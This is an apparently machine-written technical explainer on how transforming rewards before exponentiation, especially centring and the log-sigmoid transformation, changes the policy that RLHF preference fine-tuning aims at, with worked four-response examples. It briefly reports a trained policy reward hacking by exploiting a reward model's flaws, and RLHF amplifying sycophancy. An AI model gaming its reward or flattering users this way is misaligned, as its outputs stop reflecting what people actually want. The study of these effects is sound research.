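# Transforming rewards before exponentiation: how the choice changes the policy that preference fine-tuning aims at

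## How an exponentiated reward sets the probabilities of responses

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust an already capable language model to favour the responses people prefer. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, usually another language model, to give each response a number, called a reward, that reflects human preference. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. A reward transformation is a function, such as a logarithm or a cap, that developers apply to the rewards between these two steps. An increasing function keeps better responses ranked above worse ones, but it can change the gaps between their rewards. Those gaps matter because the ideal result of the second step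 depends on the exponential of the reward, which is very sensitive to their size.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models mostly learn from pairs. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

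Here $r$ is the raw reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which developers fit $r$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of winning. If the first response's reward is higher by 2, it wins 88% of the time, and if it is higher by 6, it wins 99.75% of the time. The odds that the first response beats the second are $e^{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)}$ to one, so the raw reward is on a log-odds scale. Only differences between responses to the same prompt carry meaning, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero.

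### The policy that the objective aims at

Reinforcement learning uses the word policy for a model seen as a probability distribution over complete responses. Write $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ for the base policy, the model before preference fine-tuning, and $u(x,y)$ for the utility, the number that training actually uses. Without a transformation, $u = r$. For each prompt, the second step of RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

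$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to responses that are rare under $\pi_0$. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without this penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response or responses. They argue that nobody would want this even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce a range of text.

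The maximiser has a closed form, and a few lines of algebra give it. Put both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

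The first term of the new expression does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, with value $\beta \log Z$. This requires only that $Z$ be finite, which holds whenever the set of responses is finite or the utility has an upper bound. $\pi^*$ is called the tilted policy because it is the base policy reweighted towards high utility. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof line by line. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the optimum without calculus, from the fact that KL is never negative. He also traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, and says the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

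Wang and colleagues write the coefficient $\beta$ as $\gamma$. Several other papers use $\beta$ for the inverse of this coefficient, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a strong tilt.

Training only approximates the tilted policy. Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible token sequence, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) calls infeasible. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) treats the exact tilt as a "simplifying assumption". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) adds that developers do not always use an explicit KL penalty and rarely train to convergence. It still finds the formula a reasonable model, because a policy that starts at $\pi_0$ and stops early stays near $\pi_0$. Korbak and colleagues distinguish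 aiming at the wrong distribution from failing to reach the one aimed at. A transformation's effect on the target can be calculated, but its effect on training has to be found by experiment. The identity above shows that a policy that misses the target falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, and we measure their rewards relative to the score of some reference response, so that a response with reward 0 would beat the reference half the time. With the raw reward as utility and $\beta = 1$, the tilt works out as follows.

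| Response | Base probability | Reward | Chance of beating the reference | Base probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −2 | 12% | 0.081 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 50% | 0.300 | 0.059 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 88% | 0.665 | 0.131 |
| D | 0.01 | 6 | 99.75% | 4.034 | 0.794 |

The weights sum to $Z \approx 5.08$, and dividing each weight by $Z$ gives the last column. The probability of response D rises from 1% to about 80%, which is the intended result if D is as good as its reward implies. But a reward model could easily overrate a response that the base model almost never produces, and in that case most of the tilted policy's outputs would be a mistake.

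The optimal policy still gives some probability to responses other than D. A policy that always answered D would get a reward of 6 and a KL penalty of $\log 100 \approx 4.61$, for a net value of 1.39. The tilted policy has a higher net value, $\log Z \approx 1.63$.

### Which changes to the reward matter

To see what a transformation does, compare two responses at a time. The constant $Z$ cancels:

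$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_0\mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_0)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential on the right is the odds multiplier, and halving $\beta$ squares it. Between D and C it is $e^4 \approx 55$, which turns base odds of 1 to 9 into odds of about 6 to 1. With a raw Bradley-Terry reward and $\beta = 1$, the multiplier equals the odds that an annotator would prefer the first response to the second.

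Utility affects the tilted policy only through differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt alone changes nothing. For example, adding 50 to the utility of every answer to one question would leave the policy the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method relies on the fact that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

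Multiplying the utility by the same positive constant $c$ on every prompt is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $c$, so the units of a reward have no meaning until $\beta$ is fixed. Rescaling each prompt's rewards separately, for example so that every prompt has the same spread of rewards, is equivalent to using a different $\beta$ for each prompt.

A nonlinear increasing function keeps the order of the utilities but changes the gaps between them. For example, a function might leave −2, 0 and 2 unchanged and send 6 to 3. Response D still has the highest utility, but at $\beta = 1$ its multiplier relative to C drops from 55 to $e \approx 2.7$, and the tilted policy now gives C a probability of 0.53 and D only 0.16. The function therefore preserves the ranking of the utilities and the multipliers, but the most probable response can change because the probabilities also depend on the base policy.

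The multiplier is 1 when two responses have equal utility, so their relative odds stay the same as under the base policy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that when a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the ideal RL policy keeps the base policy's odds between any two correct answers.

Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, draws $n$ responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward, with no further training. Because it only compares rewards, applying any strictly increasing function to them gives the same output. With $n = 16$ in the example, it returns D whenever D appears among the sixteen draws, which is about 15% of the time, whether D's reward is 6, 3 or 600. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) and *BOND* (2024) train a model to imitate best-of-n, so the same is true of them. This only holds for a single reward. When developers add two rewards together,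 transforming each one first can change which response has the highest total.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in RLHF than one that makes ranking errors. This result is about how training proceeds rather than the tilted policy, but it also means that developers cannot judge a reward for RLHF by its ranking alone.

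As $\beta$ shrinks towards 0, the choice of transformation stops mattering for RLHF too. On a finite set of responses, each with some base probability, any positive gap in utility produces an enormous multiplier on the odds once $\beta$ is small enough. At $\beta = 0.1$, even the compressed utility multiplies the odds of D against C by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and D gets more than 99.9% of the probability. The raw reward favours D even more strongly. A function with a flat stretch can create ties at the top, and tied responses then share the probability in their base proportions. As $\beta$ grows without limit, every utility returns the base policy, so the choice of transformation matters at values of $\beta$ between these extremes.

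### Which traits a tilt amplifies

Developers usually care less about a single response than about some trait that many responses share, such as flattery or refusal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how much a tilt changes such a trait. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it does not (any bounded score works too). Then

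$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\; e^{u/\beta}\big)$$

Tilting makes the trait more common on a prompt exactly when the trait and the exponentiated utility have a positive covariance across the base policy's responses. For a yes-or-no trait, this means that the average of $e^{u/\beta}$ is higher over base responses with the trait than over those without it. The size of the change also depends on how often the base policy shows the trait. If it does so almost always or almost never, tilting changes the trait's frequency little unless the rare cases get extreme weight.

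Comparing averages of $u$ is enough only under a weak tilt, where the change is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,u)/\beta$. Suppose that A and D agree with a false claim the user has made, while B and C correct it. The agreeing responses have a lower average reward under the base policy, −1.87 against 0.46, because A is common and has a low reward. A weak tilt therefore reduces agreement. With the raw reward, the agreement rate falls from 61% under the base policy to 44% at $\beta = 2$, but it rises to 81% at $\beta = 1$ because D's exponentiated reward, $e^6$, then dominates the average. With the compressed utility at $\beta = 1$, the rate falls to 23%.

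So with the same reward model, ranking and $\beta$, the raw reward amplifies the trait while the transformed reward suppresses it. Shapira and colleagues warn that, by the same mechanism, a few rare responses with extremely high reward can reverse the direction of the drift as the tilt gets stronger. A transformation that shrinks the gaps between the highest rewards acts on those responses.

### Why comparisons need matched KL

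The comparison above is partly unfair because the two tilts differ in strength as well as in the shape of the utility. At $\beta = 1$, the raw tilt's KL distance from the base policy is 3.37 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), while the compressed tilt's is only 1.20. Using the same $\beta$ does not separate the effects of shape and strength, because a transformation also changes the scale of the utility. Comparing the policies at matched KL controls for strength by choosing a separate $\beta$ for each utility so that both policies are equally far from the base. In the example, the raw reward needs $\beta \approx 1.64$.

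| Response | Base | Raw reward, β = 1 | Raw reward, β ≈ 1.64 | Compressed utility, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.065 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.059 | 0.255 | 0.241 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.131 | 0.260 | 0.533 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.794 | 0.334 | 0.161 |
| KL from base | 0 | 3.37 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The last two columns show the effect of shape alone, since the total movement is the same in both. The raw reward puts a third of the probability on D and leaves 15% on A, while the compressed utility takes more probability from A and moves most of the gain to C. Agreement with the false claim now falls in both cases, to 48% with the raw reward and 23% with the compressed utility, so the jump to 81% came from the raw reward's shape and strength together.

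Dymetman proves that, among all policies with a given average reward, the tilted policy has the smallest KL from the base. It follows that no policy at the same KL can have a higher average raw reward than the raw tilt. In the table, the raw tilt averages 2.22 and the compressed one 1.90. A transformation therefore always looks like a loss when measured by the original reward model, and any case for it has to rest on another measure of quality. This is why Wang and colleagues run RLHF with many values of the KL penalty, plot the outcomes against KL, and score the responses with separate evaluator models that training never optimised against. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes the comparison without any training. It samples 8,192 responses per prompt, treats them as the whole set of possible responses, and computes the tilted policy's KL and its trusted "gold" reward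 exactly on that set. Best-of-n can also be included in such comparisons because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, its KL distance is measurable even though it doesn't change the model's weights.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) warns that policies with the same KL can still differ radically in kind, and reports large variation in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect. KL is also difficult to estimate from a finite sample of text, so outside toy examples policies can be matched on KL only approximately.

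## Why a reward needs a reference point before it is bent

The compressed utility in the four-response example left rewards up to 2 unchanged and reduced a 6 to a 3. That rule made sense only because the example measured every reward relative to the score of a reference response. In a reward model trained on comparisons, the zero is arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next, so a rule like "compress everything above 2" might compress the rewards of excellent answers to one prompt and mediocre answers to another.

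### The offset that comparisons leave open

Adding any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to a reward model $r$ leaves the reward differences within each prompt unchanged. The new model therefore fits the annotators' choices exactly as well as $r$ does, and maximum likelihood cannot distinguish the two. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, so statisticians call $C(x)$ non-identifiable. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that the scores are open to a common shift unless a further constraint rules it out. The problem is worse in preference data, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

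The tilted policy also depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so developers who train on the raw reward can ignore $C(x)$. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives the same dependence on differences.

Wang and colleagues point out that any nonlinear function of the reward is sensitive to the offset, which the data doesn't determine. One example is the log-sigmoid, $u = \log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference reward (the next section derives this function from a probabilistic goal). It is almost a straight line with slope 1 far below the reference and almost flat far above it. The table applies it to the four responses at $\beta = 1$, with the reference in three places.

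| Utility | Odds multiplier, D against C | A | B | C | D | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference lowered by 4 | 1.002 | 0.573 | 0.319 | 0.097 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Log-sigmoid, original reference | 1.13 | 0.230 | 0.483 | 0.255 | 0.032 | 0.31 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference raised by 4 | 7.4 | 0.056 | 0.204 | 0.406 | 0.333 | 1.57 |
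| Raw reward | 54.6 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.131 | 0.794 | 3.37 |

Lowering the reference by 4 has the same effect as adding 4 to every reward. So the three log-sigmoid rows also show what happens if developers skip the subtraction and apply $\log\sigma$ directly to three reward models that differ only in $C(x)$. All three models fit the annotators' choices equally well, but one produces a policy almost identical to the base policy, and another produces a policy that gives D a third of the probability.

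With the reference lowered, even A beats it 88% of the time, so all four utilities are close to zero and the tilt has very little effect. With the reference raised, A, B and C all lie on the nearly straight part of the log-sigmoid, where it behaves much like the raw reward. Raising the reference further would increase the multiplier towards 54.6.

Some of this difference arises because the policies move different distances from the base, and comparing them at equal KL removes that part. When $\beta$ is set so that every policy is 1.20 nats from the base, D gets 7% with the lowered reference, 9% with the original one, 25% with the raised one and 33% with the raw reward. In the same order, A gets almost nothing, 1%, 9% and 15%. With a low reference, most of the policy's movement therefore goes into suppressing the worst response, while with a high one more of it goes into promoting the best.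 Reaching 1.20 nats takes a $\beta$ of about 0.01 with the lowered reference and 1.15 with the raised one, so a misplaced reference can also make a familiar value of $\beta$ useless.

The problem arises only when the reward model is trained on comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that if annotators instead label single responses as good or bad, a reward model trained on those labels estimates the log-odds that a response is good. A reward of zero then means the response is equally likely to be good or bad, so the reward doesn't need to be centred before the log-sigmoid is applied.

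### Offsets that leave the target alone

Developers subtract things from rewards for several reasons, and most of the subtractions have no effect on the tilted policy.

The simplest reference point is a single constant for all prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, notes that the reward model's loss is invariant to shifts in reward, and therefore adds a bias that gives the labelers' demonstrations a mean score of 0 before reinforcement learning begins. This fixes the average, but the demonstration for one prompt can still score 3 and the demonstration for another −3. A nonlinear function applied afterwards would treat those two prompts very differently.

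Developers still centre rewards in a similar way. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) adds a penalty on the square of $r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}}$, with weight 0.001, to the reward model's training objective to fix the mean reward at zero. The penalty applies to each pair, so in principle it determines $C(x)$. The best offset for a prompt puts the midpoint of its compared responses' rewards at zero. But that midpoint marks a typical response, which need not be a good one. The subsequent training maximises the reward without bending it, so the location of zero doesn't affect its target.

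The offset can also be set separately for each prompt. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample $k$ responses per prompt from the base policy before training, score them, and subtract their mean score from the reward of each new response. They call the result a contrastive reward. The subtracted mean depends only on the prompt, so the tilted policy is still exactly the one that the raw reward gives.

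Such an offset can still make training easier. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction of improvement from sampled responses, each of which contributes its reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 52 and 50, and the only parameter is the log-odds of the better one. A sample of the better response contributes 52 × 0.5 = 26, and a sample of the worse one contributes 50 × (−0.5) = −25. The average, 0.5, is correct, but the individual contributions are about fifty times larger and have opposite signs. If 51 is subtracted from both rewards, every sample contributes exactly 0.5. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most of the experiments here, already makes a similar correction with a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. A further offset helps less when the critic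 predicts well.

Shen and colleagues report sizeable gains over ordinary PPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On a summarisation task, where GPT-4 judged the responses and human annotators decided unclear cases, wins exceeded losses by 3 points with one baseline response per prompt, 15 with three and 28 with five. On helpfulness, the margin rose from 3 to 15 to 18 points, but on harmlessness it showed no clear trend. With a Mistral model, the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, barely changed (6.90 against 6.88), while the average success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

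But these experiments don't isolate the effect of the offset. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor $\lambda$ that made its running average match the original reward's. If the original rewards average 3 and the contrastive ones 0.5, then $\lambda = 6$, which has the same effect on the target as dividing $\beta$ by 6. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger tilt, and the main comparisons don't match the policies on KL.

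Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the average contrastive reward on a prompt shrinks as the reward model becomes less reliable there, and they conclude that the method penalises uncertainty. But the subtraction doesn't change the gaps between responses, so it can't make the tilted policy more cautious on those prompts, and any such benefit must arise during training.

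### What happens without centring

Centring changes the target only when a nonlinear function follows it. Wang and colleagues tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately and together on the helpfulness task. Centring alone gave the same RLHF results as the raw reward, as expected from the algebra. The log-sigmoid alone, which is equivalent to using a reference reward of 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward, while the combination did better.

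They give two reasons for the failure. A constant reference has no fixed meaning when every prompt has its own arbitrary offset. It is also hard to tell whether 0 is too high, so the function does nothing, or too low, so the utility saturates while the responses are still poor. Centring left the result unchanged, which suggests that smoother gradients don't explain the advantage of the combined transformation. The evidence comes from one task with one small policy model, and PPO's critic may have hidden a variance benefit that other algorithms would show.

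*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with S-shaped transformations such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. In its experiments on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the centred versions consistently had higher win rates than the uncentred ones. The paper attributes this to the start of training, when the policy is still the base policy and its centred rewards are near zero, where these curves are steepest and the learning signal is strongest. Removing the reference point also changes the target policy, however, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

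One of their variants, a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, is close to a test of a reference that is too high, because the shift raises the reference by 3 points. Win rates were lower early on, because a sigmoid is nearly flat far below its midpoint. Later the policy began reward hacking, earning high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws. A log-sigmoid would not stall this way, since its slope stays at about 1 below the reference.

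*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025), however, improved harmlessness with a single threshold for all prompts. Its function doubles the slope of the harmlessness reward below the threshold and grows logarithmically above it. A grid search over a few settings selected a threshold of 0. The resulting model won 75% of the untied harmlessness comparisons against a model trained on the plain sum of rewards, and the two were about equally helpful.

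So a nonlinear function can work without a prompt-specific reference. A likely reason is that a neural network's offsets aren't necessarily random, even though the data don't determine them. They depend on the network's initialisation and on how it generalises, and for harmlessness they may happen to be similar across prompts. But training doesn't guarantee this, and a second reward model trained on the same comparisons might need a new search for the threshold. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list better ways to select the threshold as a crucial piece of future work.

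### Choosing the reference

Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a reference reward that represents a good response, that the model can reach, and that lies in a range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful.

For harmlessness, the reference was the reward model's score for a canned refusal, sampled from variations of "I can't answer that", so a response counts as harmless if it scores higher than a refusal. Almost any real attempt at an answer is more helpful than a refusal, so the same reference would be far too low for helpfulness, and the log-sigmoid would saturate straight away.

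For helpfulness they instead took a high quantile of what the base policy already produces, with the 85th percentile as the default. The estimate works as follows:

1. For each training prompt, sample 64 responses from the base policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of the 64 scores.
3. Train two models that predict these two numbers from the prompt alone.
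4. Set the reference to $r_{\text{ref}}(x) = r_{\text{mean}}(x) + s \times r_{\text{std}}(x)$.

The last step assumes that a prompt's rewards follow a Gaussian distribution. Under that assumption, $s \approx 0.7$ gives the 75th percentile and $s \approx 1.04$ the 85th, so the same two predictors can estimate any quantile. When Fu and colleagues ran the method for comparison, they computed the 85th percentile from a Gaussian fitted to the reference rewards.

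The Gaussian approximation introduces error when rewards are skewed. In the four-response example, the true 85th percentile is B's reward, 0, which is the original reference. The base policy's rewards have mean −0.96 and standard deviation 1.48, so the Gaussian formula puts the reference at about 0.58. The multiplier of D over C then rises from 1.13 to 1.24. Errors in the estimated reference therefore change the target policy, although the effect here is small compared with that of moving the reference by 4.

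In the contrastive method, a poor estimate of the baseline only adds noise to training. A single random reference response would be riskier under the log-sigmoid, because in the example it would be A 60% of the time and C or D 10% of the time. Fu and colleagues reduce this kind of noise by comparing each response with ten base-policy responses and averaging the ten transformed values, although one was enough for good performance in their experiments.

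Even with better estimates, someone still has to choose which percentile to use and decide whether a percentile is the right kind of standard. The 85th percentile is relative to the base policy. A response above it can still be wrong if the base policy nearly always gets the question wrong, and most responses below it may be acceptable if the question is easy. Using a canned reply as the reference avoids this dependence on the base policy's ability, but somebody has to write a suitable one. Wang and colleagues used lower percentiles when they trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, where the references also affect how much weight each criterion gets.

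Choosing the reference reward is therefore a value judgement about what counts as good enough, even though it is a hyperparameter in the code. In the example, C would beat B 88% of the time. A developer who thinks C already answers the question well should want a multiplier for D near 1.13, while one who thinks only D does should want one closer to 7.4. The annotators' comparisons fit both views equally well.

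## The log-sigmoid transformation: aiming at responses that would be judged good

A reference reward fixes where a nonlinear function should bend, but many functions could bend there. Wang and colleagues choose one by specifying the policy they want, then solving for the utility whose exponential tilt produces it. The solution is the log-sigmoid of the centred reward, which they call the LSC (log-sigmoid-centred) transformation.

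### From a goal to a utility

Let $G$ be 1 if a response is good and 0 if it isn't. The goal is the base policy conditioned on the response being good:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) = p(y \mid x, G=1)$$

Suppose someone drew a great many responses from the base policy, showed each one to a judge, and threw away those the judge rejected. The responses left over would follow this distribution. Bayes' rule rewrites it in terms of the base policy:

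$$p(y\mid x, G=1) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\;p(G=1\mid x,y)}{p(G=1\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the share of base responses that are good, which is the same for every $y$. So the target is the base policy with each response weighted by its chance of being good. Wang and colleagues add an exponent to control how strongly the weighting acts:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\;p(G=1\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

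KL-regularised training aims at the tilted policy, which is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. The two expressions agree at every $\beta$ if $e^{u}$ equals the chance of being good, which means

$$u(x,y) = \log p(G=1\mid x,y)$$

So far "good" is only a word. Wang and colleagues define a response as good if a judge would prefer it to the reference response. The Bradley-Terry model already gives the probability of that preference as $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting it gives their Theorem 1:

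$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The proof needs only the definition of good, the Bradley-Terry model and the formula for the tilted policy.

In the four-response example, a judge would approve A 12% of the time, B 50%, C 88% and D 99.75%. Overall, the judge would approve 31% of the base policy's responses. Among the approved responses, 23% are A, 48% are B, 26% are C and 3% are D. The log-sigmoid gave these same probabilities at $\beta = 1$ with the original reference. A new judge would approve 53% of the responses from a policy with these probabilities.

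Conditioning on good does not maximize the probability of a good response. A policy that always answered D would win 99.75% of the time, but the conditioned policy still answers A nearly a quarter of the time, because the base policy produces A so often that many A's pass a single judgment.

### Reward as evidence

The idea that the tilted policy results from conditioning is older than the LSC transformation. Korbak and colleagues describe the base policy as a Bayesian prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. On this view, RL with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too hard to compute.

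In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues give an example where the reward is the log-probability that a text is non-offensive. The optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ is then the base policy conditioned on the text being non-offensive. Wang and colleagues add a way to extract such a probability from a reward model trained on comparisons, whose scores are not log-probabilities.

When the utility is a log-probability and $\beta = 1$, the normalising constant $Z$ is the probability that a random base response is good, which is 0.31 in the example. Its logarithm, −1.17, is the highest value that the training objective can reach.

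Korbak and colleagues draw on a framework called control as inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) attaches a yes-or-no "optimality" variable to every step an agent takes and sets the probability of a yes to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward for that step. Conditioning on a yes at every step then gives a policy. Rewards can't be positive under this definition, because the probability would exceed 1. Levine doesn't consider this a strong restriction, since if the reward has an upper bound, subtracting the maximum makes every reward zero or negative without changing the policy. One can also treat $e^{r}$ as a weight rather than a probability.

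The requirement that $e^{u}$ be a probability does not rule out the raw reward. In the example, subtracting the maximum of 6 gives A to D "success" probabilities of 0.03%, 0.25%, 1.8% and 100%, so the raw tilt at $\beta = 1$ is also the base policy conditioned on an event. But nobody has defined this event or would know how to check for it. C's probability is only 1.8% even though C beats the reference 88% of the time, and all four probabilities would change if a fifth response had an even higher reward.

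The log-sigmoid tilt approaches the raw tilt as the reference reward rises, so the raw tilt favours the responses with the best odds of beating a nearly unbeatable reference response. The LSC transformation instead uses a reference response that developers choose, and a person can check whether another response beats it by comparing the two texts.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects to control as inference in general. It argues that modelling the probability of optimality with exponentiated rewards produces invalid and sometimes arbitrarily poor posteriors, and that the resulting algorithms fail even on simple problems with a single choice. This objection has less force under the LSC transformation, because $e^{u}$ is the probability of winning a comparison, which can be checked against annotators' choices. The posterior is as trustworthy as the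 reward model's estimate of that probability.

### How many judges have to approve

At $\beta = 1$, the target is conditioned on one judge's approval. If $1/\beta$ is a whole number $k$, then $p(G=1\mid x,y)^{k}$ is the chance that $k$ independent judges would all prefer the response to the reference. So $\beta = 0.25$ conditions on unanimous approval by four judges, which A would get 0.02% of the time, B 6%, C 60% and D 99%. Fractional values of $1/\beta$ interpolate between these cases, and a $\beta$ above 1 gives a weaker update than a single judge's verdict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes the KL penalty as setting how far the model updates on the evidence from the reward.

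In principle, developers could sample from the target without any training by drawing responses from the base policy and simulating the judges on each one until a response passes. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as the simplest decoding-time counterpart of RLHF. In the example, it takes about 3 draws on average with one judge and 12 with four.

The KL coefficients that Wang and colleagues used for the transformed reward correspond to between 7 and 49 judges for helpfulness, and between 3.5 and 30 for harmlessness. The derivation gives no basis for choosing a particular number. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view currently offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters.

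The extra judges are also less informative than they sound, because they all rely on the same reward model. They are independent only in the sense that each makes a separate decision with the same approval probability. If the model gives a bad response a 99.75% chance of beating the reference, the response will very probably be approved by every simulated judge, whether there are four or forty.

### Where the utility is steep and where it is flat

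The effect of the log-sigmoid on training incentives is easiest to see from its slope. Write $t = r - r_{\text{ref}}$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\sigma(t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$$

which is the probability that the reference would win. This is why the function is nearly straight far below the reference and nearly flat far above it. The slope is 0.88 at A, 0.5 at B, 0.12 at C and 0.002 at D.

The utility also never exceeds zero. B's utility is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so at $\beta = 1$ no response can have an odds multiplier above 2 against B, however high its reward. With the raw reward as the utility, the multiplier has no upper limit.

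Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses that would beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, which correspond to rewards of about 4.6 and 6.9 on the log-odds scale. At $\beta = 1$, the raw tilt therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by about 10, while the transformed tilt multiplies them by $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.01$. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. They also doubt that a learned reward model could reliably tell them apart, in which case the raw tilt's tenfold shift would be based on noise.

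The second argument is hard to dispute, but the first depends on how bad a losing response is. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A multiplier of 1.01 seems about right if a failure is a slightly dull answer, but a developer might well want the factor of 10 if it is dangerous medical advice. Theorem 1 doesn't settle this, because it assumes the aim is to condition on the response being good.

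To compare the two utilities fairly, we need policies with the same KL divergence from the base. In the four-response example, the log-sigmoid policy with $\beta = 0.25$ is 1.52 nats from the base, and the raw-reward policy is the same distance away with $\beta \approx 1.5$.

| Response | Base | Raw reward, β ≈ 1.5 | Log-sigmoid, β = 0.25 | Odds multiplier over the response above it, raw | Odds multiplier over the response above it, log-sigmoid |
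|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.001 | – | – |
| B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 3.8 | 310 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 14 | 1.6 |

The raw tilt changes the relative odds of C and D the most, though both are probably fine, while the log-sigmoid tilt has its largest effect between A and B, where a judge's verdict is most likely to change. The log-sigmoid tilt almost eliminates A, which the raw tilt still produces 12% of the time, and makes C the usual answer.

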